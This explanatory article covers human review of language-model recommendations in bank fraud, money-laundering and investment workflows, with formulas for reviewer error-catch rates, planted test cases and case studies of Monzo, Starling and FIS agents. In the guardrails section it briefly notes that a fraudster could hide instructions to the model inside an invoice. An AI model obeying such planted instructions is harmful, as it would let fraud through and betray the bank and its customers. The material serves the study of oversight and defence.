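# Human approval of language-model recommendations in banking: fraud alerts and investment advice

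## How a bank puts a person between a model's recommendation and the decision

Human approval means that a model's recommendation takes effect only once a person accepts it. Engineers and regulators often call this "human in the loop". When software flags a payment as possible fraud, matches a customer's name to a sanctions list, or proposes an investment for a client, a bank employee reviews the recommendation and accepts or overrules it. Banks use human approval partly because regulators in many countries want a person to answer for the decision, and partly because somebody has to catch the model's mistakes.

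Two kinds of model produce such recommendations. A predictive model learns from labelled past cases and outputs a score or probability, such as the chance that a payment is fraudulent. A language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text and can read and write it. An LLM can go through a case file and write up a recommendation with reasons, which used to be the work of an analyst or an adviser. The employee who approves the write-up may check it against the evidence or may just sign it. Approval without any check that could find an error is usually called rubber-stamping. When the model is good, rubber-stamping looks much like careful review from the outside.

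### From a payment to a closed case or a report

Take a customer who normally pays rent and groceries, and who one evening sends £6,000 to an account she has never paid before. Her payment goes through roughly these steps:

1. Software scores the payment. Fixed rules (new payee, unusual amount) and a predictive model usually work together here. Other software compares the names on the payment with sanctions lists.
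2. If the score passes a threshold, or a name looks enough like a listed one, the system raises an alert, which means that it flags the transaction, customer or name match for review. An alert on a harmless customer or transaction is a false positive. A lower threshold produces more false positives, and a higher one lets more true cases through with nobody looking at them.
3. An employee carries out level-1 review, a quick check. She either discounts the alert, closing it as harmless, or escalates it for deeper investigation.
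4. A more senior analyst carries out level-2 review on whatever the first check could not clear, going through the transaction history, the customer's background and the other party to the payment.
5. The case ends. The bank closes it, blocks the payment, or files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. It may also watch the customer more closely or end the relationship.

According to *AML Alert Investigation Workflow* by Sanction Scanner, which sells screening software, an anti-money-laundering (AML) alert typically takes five to ten minutes to review at level 1 and two to eight hours at level 2. These are a vendor's round numbers, but if they are roughly right, one needless escalation takes as much staff time as a dozen level 1 checks, and possibly far more.

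The time a reviewer has depends on the kind of alert. A suspected fraud is urgent because the money may be gone once the payment leaves. A possible sanctions match also holds up a payment while someone compares names and dates of birth. Money laundering tends to show up as a pattern over weeks, after the payments have gone through, so the reviewer works to the deadline for filing a report. In the United States, according to the consultancy KPMG, that is 30 days from the detection of facts that may justify filing.

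The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which publishes the manual for US bank examiners, describes much the same chain in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering). The bank spots unusual activity, manages alerts, decides whether to file a report, and then completes and files it. The FFIEC warns that a breakdown in any one of these steps can damage the reporting.

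Mistakes in review are hardest to see when an alert is closed. An escalated alert gets a second, longer review that reveals a mistaken escalation within hours, but a closed alert usually gets no second review. A mistaken closure becomes a missed case, meaning a true case of fraud, laundering or a sanctions match that the bank discounted or never flagged. The bank may also record few reasons for its closures, which leaves it little to test its reviewers against later. According to KPMG's summary of answers that US agencies published in October 2025, the law does not require a bank to document a decision not to file a report. However, the examination steps in a 2024 version of the FFIEC manual had examiners ask whether the bank had procedures for documenting such decisions, and the Federal Reserve text of the 2025 answers says that the answers do not change any existing requirement.

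### From a client profile to the client's decision

Investment advice starts with an adviser or an online questionnaire collecting the client's income, savings, debts, aims, investment experience and willingness to bear losses. Suppose a client of 58 has €80,000, wants to buy a flat in three years and could not stand to lose more than a tenth of the money. The adviser or software uses this profile to propose an investment.

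A suitability check comes next. Suitability is the legal duty to recommend only investments that fit the client's aims, means and tolerance for risk. Software can test some of this. For example, it can flag that a fund with 80% of its money in shares is too risky for this client and wrong for a three-year horizon. Other parts require judgement, such as whether she understood the question about losses when she answered it. The adviser then signs off the proposal and explains it and its costs to the client, who accepts it, refuses it or asks for something else.

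The recommendation therefore passes through two people, the adviser and then the client, before the purchase. The client is a weak check on the model, since a client who could judge the proposal alone would have little need for an adviser. What counts as an error also differs between fraud alerts and investment advice. An alert is in principle true or false, even if the bank never finds out which. A suitable investment can lose money and an unsuitable one can make a profit, so the return is not enough to judge whether the recommendation was right. A tester can know the right answer beforehand for only some parts of a proposal, such as whether it breaches the client's risk limit or states the wrong fee.

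### Four jobs for a language model

An LLM can enter either workflow at several points. Gabani's (2026) single-author survey, *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, distinguishes seven roles, including feature extractor, explanation generator, reviewer assistant and classifier. Four jobs are enough to describe who decides: extracting facts, summarising a case, recommending a decision, and deciding alone.

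The LLM can extract facts, such as a date of birth from a passport scan, the purpose of a payment from an invoice, or a client's income from a payslip. The employee still weighs the facts and decides. She can check each one quickly if the screen links it to its source in the document. Even this simple task can cause harm, because a wrong date of birth can make a true sanctions match look false.

A summary also leaves the decision with the employee, but the LLM selects which facts she sees. If it condenses three years of transactions into a page and leaves out a relevant fact, nothing on the page shows the omission. To find it, she has to go back to the file, which the summary was meant to spare her. The same is true for an adviser who reads a summary of a client's correspondence before a meeting.

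When an LLM recommends an action, such as "close this alert" or "move a third of the portfolio into bonds", the person's job is reduced to accepting or overruling it. This is human approval in the strict sense. The same LLM often writes the summary below the recommendation, so a wrong recommendation can come with a selection of evidence that supports it.

If the LLM decides alone, the alert closes or the trade goes through without anyone's approval. People still set limits on what it may decide, handle complaints and audit a sample of decisions afterwards. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, proposes a rule of thumb that requires about 3/*q* audits without an error before a bank skips review, where *q* is the highest error rate at which skipping it is acceptable. If the model errs in a share *q* of cases, the chance that *n* independent audits find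 no errors is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*q*. A bank that tolerates one missed case per 1,000 closures therefore needs about 3,000 audits, all without an error, before it drops the reviewer.

In most of the fraud and investigation sources that Gabani reviewed, the LLM has a selective or supporting role around an existing workflow, so on paper it stays within the first three jobs. In practice, the line between recommending and deciding alone can disappear. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process amounts to automation, whatever the organisation chart shows. A bank needs to measure how its reviewers handle the model's outputs to find out whether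 the model is recommending or deciding alone.

### Three rates and a formula

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of all recommendations that the reviewer overrules. Any case-management system can report it. It mixes together two things that ought to stay apart:

- the error-catch rate, *c*: the share of the model's wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrules;
- the wrongful-override rate, *w*: the share of the model's correct recommendations that the reviewer overrules.

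Let *a* be the model's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are correct. For a binary decision such as close or escalate, overruling a wrong recommendation automatically gives the right one, and overruling a right one gives the wrong one. Of the correct recommendations a share 1 − *w* survives the review, and of the wrong ones the reviewer rescues a share *c*. Hence:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

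Without a reviewer, the accuracy would be *a*. The reviewer therefore changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*, which is an improvement only if (1 − *a*)*c* exceeds *aw*. A model that is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a reviewer who catches half of them repairs 25. If she also spoils 25 of the 950 correct ones, she has gained nothing, so *w* must stay below 25/950, or about 2.6%. A more accurate model leaves less room for unnecessary objections. If the model is right 99% of the time and the reviewer still catches half the errors, the limit on *w* drops to about 0.5%.

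Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) use the same accounting in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* to derive a limit that doesn't depend on *c*. If a reviewer's override rate is more than twice the model's error rate, she always lowers accuracy, because even if she caught every error, she would overrule more correct recommendations than wrong ones. For the 95% model, the limit is 10%. Below the limit, the override rate alone is a poor guide to whether she improves accuracy. In their example, a model makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and the person overrules three, an override rate of 30%. Accuracy rises to 100% if those three were wrong and falls to 40% if they were all right.

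The formula treats all errors alike, but some do a bank more damage than others. A missed case may mean a stolen deposit or a sanctions breach, while needlessly escalating a case the model rightly recommended closing takes up some hours of a senior analyst's time. If a missed case does *k* times the damage of a needless escalation, the condition for reviewing recommendations to close becomes *k*(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*. A reviewer can then be worth having even if she lowers the share of correct decisions. The bank's management (and, in effect, its supervisors) has to choose *k*, since data on reviewers cannot determine it.

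### Ten thousand alerts

Suppose 10,000 alerts come in, of which 200 are true. The model recommends closing 9,000 alerts, including 10 true ones, and escalating the other 1,000, including the remaining 190 true ones. The most important mistakes are the 10 true alerts it recommends closing, so the table covers only the 9,000 recommendations to close and four imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Closures overruled | Override rate | True cases caught | Wrongful-override rate |
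|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0.11% | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| Rubber-stamper | 0 | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Overrules ten at random | 10 | 0.11% | almost certainly none | 0.11% |
| Cautious | 455 | 5.1% | 5 of 10 | 5.0% |

The override rate barely separates the perfect reviewer (0.11%) from the rubber-stamper (0%), and it does not separate the perfect reviewer from the random one at all. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes how often a person follows the model from how well she tells good advice from bad. These need separate measures because a reviewer can, like the random one, follow the model exactly as often as she should but on the wrong occasions.

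The cautious reviewer has by far the highest override rate, which a manager might take as proof of diligence. She catches five of the missed cases, which is half of them, but she also sends 450 harmless alerts to level 2. Investigating those alerts takes 900 to 3,600 hours, at two to eight hours each. Her overrides lower accuracy on the closures from 99.9% to 94.9%. She is still worth having if one missed case does more damage than 90 needless escalations, as a serious sanctions breach well might.

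*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that build and test software, takes a stricter view of override rates. It holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is right over a long enough period, but an analyst who handles 500 of these 9,000 closures has about a 56% chance of receiving none of the ten errors, in which case she should never overrule the model. When errors are this rare, a bank would have to pool many months of decisions before a low override rate was evidence that any analyst was reviewing poorly. A random re-check of 500 closures has the same problem, since more often than not it would find no errors, however poor the review had been.

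### Planted cases

Rather than wait for natural errors, the bank can slip planted cases, whose answers it already knows, into the reviewer's ordinary queue. To estimate the error-catch rate, it can take confirmed past fraud cases, change the details so that nobody recognises them, attach a plausible recommendation to close, and count how many the reviewer overrules. Harmless alerts with a correct recommendation to close, planted the same way, give the wrongful-override rate. If the bank plants 100 wrong recommendations, a reviewer who catches half of all errors will usually overrule between 40 and 60, which is precise enough to act on.

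Airports already use planted threats to measure and maintain screeners' attention. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, in which software adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she found them. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option in its guidance *Human review*, and it expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests occasionally measuring how many planted errors the reviewer finds without the machine's help. A low number means the reviewer lacks the competence to find them, which redesigning the approval screen won't fix.

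The main weakness of planted cases is that they can make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rarer. Adding 100 planted cases to the 9,000 closures raises the share of true cases from 0.11% to about 1.2%, which makes the test easier than the job. Invented errors may also be cruder than the model's own. *Counting the Bandages* raises both concerns about its planted errors, though the reviewers in its tests were AI models, not people. A bank can reduce these problems by spreading the planted cases thinly over a year and copying them from mistakes found in a backtest, which runs the system on past cases whose outcomes are known. It also has to remove each planted case before anyone files a report on the fictitious customer.

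A bank can test its investment advisers by planting bad proposals, but only where there is a right answer. For example, it could plant a proposal to put a client with a three-year horizon into a share fund and see whether the adviser signs it. This test would be hard to run with a proposal that is only second-best.

### Why reviewers accept too much or too little

A low error-catch rate can have several causes. Researchers most often discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The EDPS notes that this bias grows when the machine works on complex or specialised data that the person feels unqualified to question. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the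 system altogether, sometimes because they have seen it fail. In the formula, automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion raises *w*. The same person may show both, in different kinds of cases.

People also rubber-stamp recommendations for reasons other than bias. Someone with 200 alerts to clear by evening may doubt a recommendation and approve it anyway. Others fear being blamed if they overrule the machine and it turns out to have been right. The EDPS describes a profiling algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could formally override it, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, so the override rate in such an office reflects its management more than its advisers' judgment.

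Experimenters use the judge-advisor design to separate the effect of the advice from the reviewer's own ability. The participant (the judge) decides a case alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. Suppose an alert is a true match and the analyst at first wants to escalate it, but the model recommends closing it. If she keeps her decision, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classes that as correct self-reliance, and if she switches, as over-reliance. If she instead wants to close the alert at first and the model recommends escalating it, switching counts as correct AI reliance and refusing to switch as incorrect self-reliance, which is where algorithm aversion would appear. If she and the model agree from the start, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on it.

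*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, explains two ratios that summarise the results. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that the person keeps when the model's advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that the person changes to follow the model's advice when that advice is right. Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, which a plain agreement rate counts as if they showed reliance.

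The error-catch rate, *c*, can be split into two factors using the first of these ratios, relative self-reliance. It is roughly a person's unaided success rate on the cases that the model gets wrong, multiplied by her relative self-reliance. This leaves aside the rare case in which she and the model are both wrong at first and she then corrects herself. An analyst who would recognise 60% of the model's errors alone but defers to the model on half of those catches 30%, as does an analyst who would recognise only 30% but never defers. Both would get the same score on planted cases that show the recommendation from the start, even though the first needs a different screen or a different boss and the second needs training.

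Schoeffer and colleagues criticise this design because many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the machine's output arrives, and because a first answer can itself anchor people, making them reluctant to change it. Their framework therefore assumes that the recommendation comes first, as it does in most approval screens. Raees and Papangelis found the two-step design in 20 of their 22 studies. They also found that 20 of the 22 used novices or crowd workers, so numbers from this literature may not apply to bank staff.

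A bank could still use the design for its own staff. The EDPS suggests asking operators for their own decision before they see the system's, in tasks that are not time-sensitive. That would suit money-laundering alerts at level 1 far better than payments waiting to go out. An analyst who first works through every alert alone saves no time by using the model, so a bank could realistically do this only for a sample of alerts.

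LLMs raise a further difficulty, because the design assumes one clear piece of advice that a person either accepts or rejects. When the advice is an amount, a finer measure is the weight of advice, which divides the distance the person moved by the distance between her first answer and the advice. An adviser who would have put 40% of a portfolio into shares, reads a proposal of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of one half. But an LLM's proposal is mostly prose. An adviser may keep the fund and reject the reasoning, or accept the reasoning and pick another fund. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that neither agreement nor switching describes these cases well. They propose studies with planted errors that record how much of the text the person changes, whether she opens the sources, and how often she verifies anything.

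## Monzo and Starling: two ways to build a language model into fraud and money-laundering checks

Monzo and Starling are British banks that people use mainly through a phone app. Monzo has more than 14 million customers and Starling around five million. At Monzo, an LLM reads what customers write about a suspicious payment, and predictive models use its output to estimate the chance of fraud. At Starling, an AI agent investigates a money-laundering alert from start to finish and issues a decision. An agent here is software that carries out a task in several steps, usually with an LLM performing or choosing the steps.

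### Monzo's agent, step by step

Until recently, if Monzo wanted to take a customer's explanation of a payment into account, an investigator had to read it. The customer sometimes waited hours, perhaps in the middle of a big purchase. Monzo's *Combining generative AI and predictive modelling to fight financial crime*, an undated post by the bank, describes the "Fraud Prevent" agent that now does this reading. For the customer who sends £6,000 to an account she has never paid before, it would work like this:

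1. A set of predictive models scores the payment, as it does every transaction. Each outputs a probability of fraud, and Monzo combines these into a transaction score.
2. If the score is high, the app interrupts the payment with a short questionnaire, which asks things like who the money is for and why she is sending it. She can add evidence, such as an invoice or a screenshot of a chat.
3. An LLM goes through her answers and evidence, together with what the bank knows about the payment.
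4. The LLM turns all this into structured features. Another predictive model takes these, along with other features of the questionnaire, and outputs a questionnaire score, which is also a probability of fraud.
5. Monzo combines the transaction score and the questionnaire score into a final probability.
6. If that probability is low, the payment goes ahead. Otherwise a human investigator looks into the case.

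The agent takes under 10 seconds, according to Monzo, so the customer can wait in the app while it runs.

The transaction models don't need text. Monzo's *Representation Learning for Enhanced Fraud Detection* describes one design, a neural network that uses shared layers to predict whether a payment is fraudulent, the payment method and the type of fraud. This design is meant to help the network use what it learns from one kind of fraud to recognise others.

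The features from the LLM include how coherent the customer's story is, whether the evidence is relevant and what important information is missing. For example, a customer might write that she is paying a builder's deposit and attach an invoice that names a different account holder. The LLM might rate her story as coherent and her evidence as weak, and note that nothing explains the other name. Monzo does not disclose the details because fraudsters would use them to get around its controls.

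### Why the language model does not judge fraud

Monzo does not ask the LLM whether a payment is fraudulent. In the bank's experience, LLMs can sort cases into low, medium and high risk groups that broadly match what happens later, but it is hard to make them more accurate. Predictive models trained on past fraud produce better calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the payments that score 20% turn out to be fraud.

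A bank needs calibrated probabilities to decide which payments to review. Suppose sending a payment to an investigator costs £15 in staff time and annoyance to the customer, and the investigator stops every fraud she sees. Review is then worth it when the probability of fraud times the amount exceeds £15. The threshold is 0.25% for a £6,000 payment and 5% for a £300 payment. A "medium risk" label cannot be compared with either threshold. The bank could use the share of past "medium" cases that were fraud as the probability, but then every medium case would get the same number, however different the cases were.

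Monzo publishes no measurements to support this view of LLMs, so it is hard to know how large the gap is or whether newer models have narrowed it. Whatever the gap, the design has another advantage. If the LLM's ratings of a story's coherence predict fraud poorly, the predictive model learns from past outcomes to give them little weight. But this only works for errors that show up in those outcomes. Fraudsters often tell their victims what to say to the bank, and a rehearsed story can be very coherent. The predictive model can learn to discount such stories only if the bank later found out that earlier ones were false.

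To combine the two scores, Monzo trains a further model on the outputs of the earlier ones, a method called stacking. The bank does not publish its formula. A simple version would be a logistic regression:

log-odds(final) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × log-odds(transaction) + *b*₂ × log-odds(questionnaire)

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and training on past cases sets the three weights. With invented weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.8, a payment with a transaction score of 10% gets a combined score of 0.7% if its questionnaire score is 1%, and 27% if its questionnaire score is 60%. The weights have to come from data because the two scores overlap. The LLM's input also includes details of the payment, so a formula that treated the scores as separate evidence would count some facts twice.

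The LLM in this system only extracts facts, the most limited role it could have. But the system as a whole lets payments through without human review, because investigators see only the payments it selects using the final probability. If it lets a fraudulent payment through, no investigator will catch the mistake. However, filtering out easy cases means that fraud makes up a larger share of what investigators review, which makes it easier to spot.

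It is unknown how well Monzo's investigators do with these cases. Monzo has not published whether they see the LLM's written analysis or the final probability, or how often they release a payment that the system has flagged. Seeing "27%" before opening the file may change how an investigator handles it.

### What Monzo reports about the results

Monzo reports that the agent lets it prevent over 20% more authorised fraud, both in number of cases and in pounds. In authorised fraud, someone deceives the victim into making the payment herself. The bank also reports that fewer legitimate payments now go to human review, but gives no number.

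The two results are more convincing together than either would be alone. A bank can always stop more fraud by lowering its threshold, but then it also sends more legitimate payments to review. If both figures improved, as Monzo says, the system must have become better at telling fraud from legitimate payments, unless something else changed at the same time.

It is hard to tell whether something else changed, because Monzo doesn't state the period or report a control group. If fraudsters made 20% more attempts, an unchanged system would prevent about 20% more fraud. Monzo could rule this out with a randomised comparison in which some flagged payments went through the old process in the same weeks. Monzo also doesn't say what share of fraud it stopped before, which greatly affects how far missed frauds fell. If it used to stop 50 of every 100 frauds, 20% more means 60, and missed frauds fall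 by a fifth, from 50 to 40. If it used to stop 80, it would now stop 96, cutting missed frauds by four fifths, from 20 to 4.

In *The fraud scorecard problem*, Ciobanu (2026) makes a similar complaint about another Monzo figure, that the bank prevented 2.9 times as much fraud by value in 2025 as in 2024. She points out that such figures can be true without showing whether a bank is getting better at stopping fraud, and that nearly everyone in the industry has a reason to prefer a metric that shows progress.

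Refund decisions, at least, get an outside check from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms in the UK. It found that Monzo had wrongly decided 34% of 3,372 fraud and scam complaints, according to The Paypers' *Monzo wrongly rejected refunds to thousands of fraud victims*. The rates for NatWest (33%) and HSBC (32%) were similar. These figures cover complaints that customers took to the ombudsman and that were closed in 2024, so they don't measure how well Monzo prevents fraud or how well its agent performs. Nobody has published a similar count of wrong decisions for the payments that the agent lets through.

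### Starling's 17-second investigator

In October 2026 the trade publication The Paypers reported that Starling had deployed an "agentic financial crime investigator". It receives an alert from the bank's transaction-monitoring systems, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. An analyst doing the same work gathers identity documents, account history, device and login data, information about the other party and any earlier alerts, and writes down the reasons for the decision.

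Starling's agent almost certainly uses an LLM, since it writes up investigations, but the bank has not confirmed this or disclosed whether the agent runs on another company's LLM or on Starling's own system. Starling also has not published how many alerts the agent handles, the agent's false-positive rate or how long investigations took before it was introduced.

The most important missing detail is how much of the agent's work people review. "Issues a decision" could mean that the agent closes alerts without anyone's approval, that an analyst signs off every decision, or that the agent closes only the simplest alerts alone. If an analyst has to read the audit trail and approve the result, and this takes her five minutes, the whole process takes five minutes and 17 seconds. If she approves it in 20 seconds, she is probably rubber-stamping. Bernadette Smith, Starling's chief customer and banking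 officer, expects financial-crime compliance to depend on built-in AI agents that work in milliseconds rather than on larger teams of analysts. This suggests that Starling wants less human review, but it doesn't show how much there is now.

Starling is clearer about approval when it comes from a customer. According to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant* (2026), customers will be able to set up a payment by speaking to the app, but the money will leave only after they tap to authorise it.

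Speed also matters for different reasons at the two banks. A Monzo customer is waiting to pay, so an agent that took ten minutes would be of little use to her. Money-laundering alerts are less urgent, but handling them faster means Starling's staff spend less time on each one and fewer pile up.

An agent that investigates alerts quickly can still only work on the alerts it receives. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fined Starling £28,959,426 because its sanctions screening was inadequate and because it repeatedly opened accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. Starling had grown from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and its controls had not kept up. According to The Paypers, the bank screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list until early 2023 and had no formal method for testing its screening. An agent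 that investigated every alert perfectly would have missed all the names on the rest of the list. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* cites an Interpol estimate that the financial industry as a whole detects only about 2% of global financial-crime flows.

Starling also questions customers before they pay, but its check is weaker than Monzo's because customers have to opt in and decide for themselves whether to pay. The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches AI Scam Intelligence agent* describes the tool, Scam Intelligence, in which an LLM (Google's Gemini) asks about a payment that the customer says she plans to make. If she wants to send £3,000 for a new partner's flight, it asks how they met and why the partner can't pay. If her answers match a known kind of fraud, it recommends that she talk to the bank's support team, though a victim who trusts the fraudster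 may well ignore this advice. Monzo's questionnaire, by contrast, appears whenever the transaction score is high, and the answers help determine whether the payment goes through.

### Other banks keep the analyst's signature

The software company FIS sells US banks an agent for the same kind of investigation, built on Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026), everything the agent produces is a recommendation, and no case closes until an analyst confirms it. The agent links each statement to the record, document or cheque image it comes from. The system logs the recommendation, the reasons and the analyst's decision. A bank can use these logs to calculate how often analysts override the agent, but it would need planted cases to measure how often they catch its errors.

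The analyst may not have time to find an error. Amalgamated Bank, which helped to design the agent, compared its current workflow with what it expects the agent to do, and projects that level-1 review time will fall by more than 90% and level-2 time by about 98%. Applied to Sanction Scanner's round numbers, these cuts would leave at most 30 to 60 seconds for a level-1 alert and about two and a half to ten minutes for a level-2 case. Ten minutes with linked sources may be enough to check the main claims, but probably not to find something the agent left out.

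Banks' savings so far are smaller. ANI's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* reports McKinsey's claim that banks have cut human processing time in these investigations by more than 40%. McKinsey advises banks on such projects, so it has an interest in their success. It also found the agents' reports more complete than analysts' reports when measured against a checklist. But a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion, and might look more convincing to the person who has to approve it.

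The German bank Commerzbank also leaves the decision with its staff. Its former compliance chief, Hans-Georg Beyer, says in the same article that "all judgments remain with our team". For *AI governance in AML compliance*, Ifrim (2026) interviewed Osman Saçarçelik, who heads the bank's global standards for preventing money laundering. He does not consider fully autonomous decisions a realistic use in risk-relevant areas and sees more value in preparatory work that experts then verify. Commerzbank's approach appears to conflict with Starling's announcement, unless Starling's analysts review more than Starling has said.

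### Fitting the agent into the bank

The LLM is only a small part of the system, since the bank first has to give it the data. Starling built its investigator into its core banking engine, the software that keeps the accounts, so the agent can read transactions and past behaviour directly. A bank that buys an agent has to connect it to its existing systems. FIS has built these connections for two of its own core platforms, and a third is to follow. Connecting the data is worth some effort because analysts spend 40% to 60% of their investigation time assembling it, according to research by the vendor AnChain.AI that FIS cites.

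Giving the LLM all the data at once does not work well either. Monzo learned this from a different agent, which answers customers' questions and carries out simple requests. According to Monzo's *Engineering the Future of Customer Operations*, this agent first works out what the customer wants and only then receives the relevant data. When Monzo added transaction history in this way, the share of transaction queries the agent resolved rose by 10 percentage points.

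The bank also has to write down its procedure. According to Monzo, understanding the existing process, agreeing on it and deciding how it should change for an agent takes longer than building the agent, partly because the bank reuses the same components. Within a year Monzo added three more agents, one for requests to raise a payment limit and two for customers who report a fraud.

The process takes longer because vague instructions have to be made precise. A procedure might tell investigators to ask for more evidence "if the invoice looks unusual". Experienced staff use their own judgement, and two of them may disagree without noticing. Before an agent can follow the procedure, somebody has to approve a definition of "unusual". Monzo writes each process for its customer-service agent as plain-text instructions, with a note on when to use it and which tools to call, such as one that blocks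 a card. The agent picks the process that fits, makes a plan and updates it as it learns more. Customers contact the bank about more than 150 kinds of problem, and the first processes took a lot of manual work.

Guardrails are checks that intervene when an LLM's input or output looks wrong. Monzo's customer-service agent has guardrails that look for hallucinations (statements the model has made up) and for content that breaks the rules. At first, Monzo passed the conversation to a human specialist whenever a guardrail was triggered. It later had the agent write a new answer when a hallucination was detected, which reduced unnecessary handovers. However, if the second answer is also made up and the check misses it, no specialist sees it. The fraud agent also has guardrails, though Monzo does not describe them. Checking is harder there because a fraudster may have written the invoice that the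 LLM reads, and could have hidden instructions to the LLM in it.

Monzo's agents reach their LLMs through a gateway, software that connects them to several vendors. This lets the bank switch if a vendor has an outage, raises its prices or withdraws a model. A bank may also have to switch because of its own rules. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) gives the example of a company that restricts which models it permits and may then have to re-evaluate, change or pause its agents.

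A gateway makes it easy to switch LLMs, but the new one may behave differently. In Monzo's design, the predictive model that scores the questionnaire was trained on the ratings of a particular LLM. If a new LLM rated all customers' stories as more coherent, the predictive model would score them as lower risk and more fraud would get through, even if the new LLM were better at reading. The bank would have to retrain the predictive model on the new ratings before switching.

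### Backtests, shadow running and staged release

Monzo does this training inside its backtesting harness, software that runs a whole agent over many thousands of recent past cases and measures the results. A single run includes the LLM's steps and the training of the predictive models. Testing the parts separately is not enough, because a change that improves one component can cause failures elsewhere in the workflow, as Monzo found in customer service.

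Errors in the recorded outcomes make a backtest less reliable. If an investigator blocked a legitimate payment and the customer gave up, the file may still record a prevented fraud, and an agent that repeats the mistake will be scored as correct. The bank must also remove notes that the investigator wrote after her decision, because the LLM could otherwise read the answer in them. It has to test the predictive models on later cases than the ones it trained them on, or they will look better than they are.

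Conversational agents are harder to backtest. Monzo started with a "golden set" of 100 conversations that its experts had approved, and replayed them message by message. The bank acknowledges that 100 conversations are too few to represent everything customers ask. Even a run with no errors would only rule out error rates above about 3%. In longer conversations, the agent also soon asks something the human specialist never asked, so the customer's recorded reply no longer fits. Monzo now uses LLMs to play the customers, based on real conversations, along with a simulated bank in which a blocked card stays blocked. It is unclear how closely the simulated customers resemble worried real ones.

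The usual next step is shadow running, in which the system handles live cases but its output has no effect. In fraud review, investigators would still decide every case without seeing the agent's result, and the bank would later compare their decisions with the agent's. Because the investigators decide independently, the bank can learn from each disagreement about either the agent or the investigators. Neither Monzo nor Starling has described such a phase for its financial-crime agent.

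Monzo released its customer-service agent in stages instead. At first, a person reviewed every message before it went out. Once Monzo was satisfied that the agent was safe and useful, it let the agent talk to customers directly and checked every conversation afterwards, then reduced the share it checked as it gained confidence.

This protects customers better than an immediate launch would, but it is weaker evidence than shadow running because the reviewers saw the agent's draft before forming their own answer. Monzo does not report how many drafts the reviewers changed or whether it planted any errors, so it is hard to tell how much confidence it should take from their approvals.

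A bank can test whether an LLM gives the same answer twice without knowing the right answer. ANI's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* covers a McKinsey report from October 2026 in which one bank ran ten evaluations of AI outputs in customer onboarding, the checks on new customers. The bank required at least 80% accuracy and 70% consistency between repeated runs. Across published evaluations, consistency ranged from 72% to 100%. Even the weakest result would have met the bank's minimum, although about one run in four gave a different answer to the same input. For a fraud alert, this would mean that the outcome sometimes depended on when the model was run. A highly consistent model can also be wrong, since it can make the same mistake every time.

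CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese summary of the report, adds that AI does better on tasks that are easy to check against data than on judging, for example, whether a customer's behaviour makes sense or whether a negative news story is about the right person. Such judgements are a large part of investigators' work. The results come mostly from European banks in 2025 and 2026.

The tests also have to be repeated often. According to McKinsey, companies often need to adjust agents in production every couple of days as models, systems and business requirements change. A bank can't go back to having people review every message for a few weeks after each adjustment, so in practice it relies on automated backtests for most changes and has to decide which ones are big enough to need human review again.

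### What the human reviewers cost

McKinsey estimates from its own analysis that when an AI agent performs a customer-service task in a bank, human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs. Tokens, the units of text that LLM vendors charge for, make up 20% to 25%. Variable costs rise with each task, so they exclude the cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. The split may differ for fraud checks, because fraud investigators probably cost more per hour and take longer over each case, but their cases may also use more tokens.

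If the estimate is roughly right, halving token prices would lower variable costs by 10% to 12.5%, while halving human review would lower them by 35% to 37.5%. So the easiest way to save money is to review less. In customer onboarding, McKinsey expects experts to review only 10% to 20% of the agent's runs. If a bank reviews 15% of runs and this makes up 73% of its variable costs, reviewing every run would make those costs about five times as high.

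The balance of costs may shift as agents use more tokens. Bautzer reported for Reuters in November 2026 (*Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*) that spending on tokens could easily reach 20% of banks' total labour costs, partly because agents that communicate with each other use tokens quickly. Human review would then be a smaller share of the total cost, though it would still cost as much as before.

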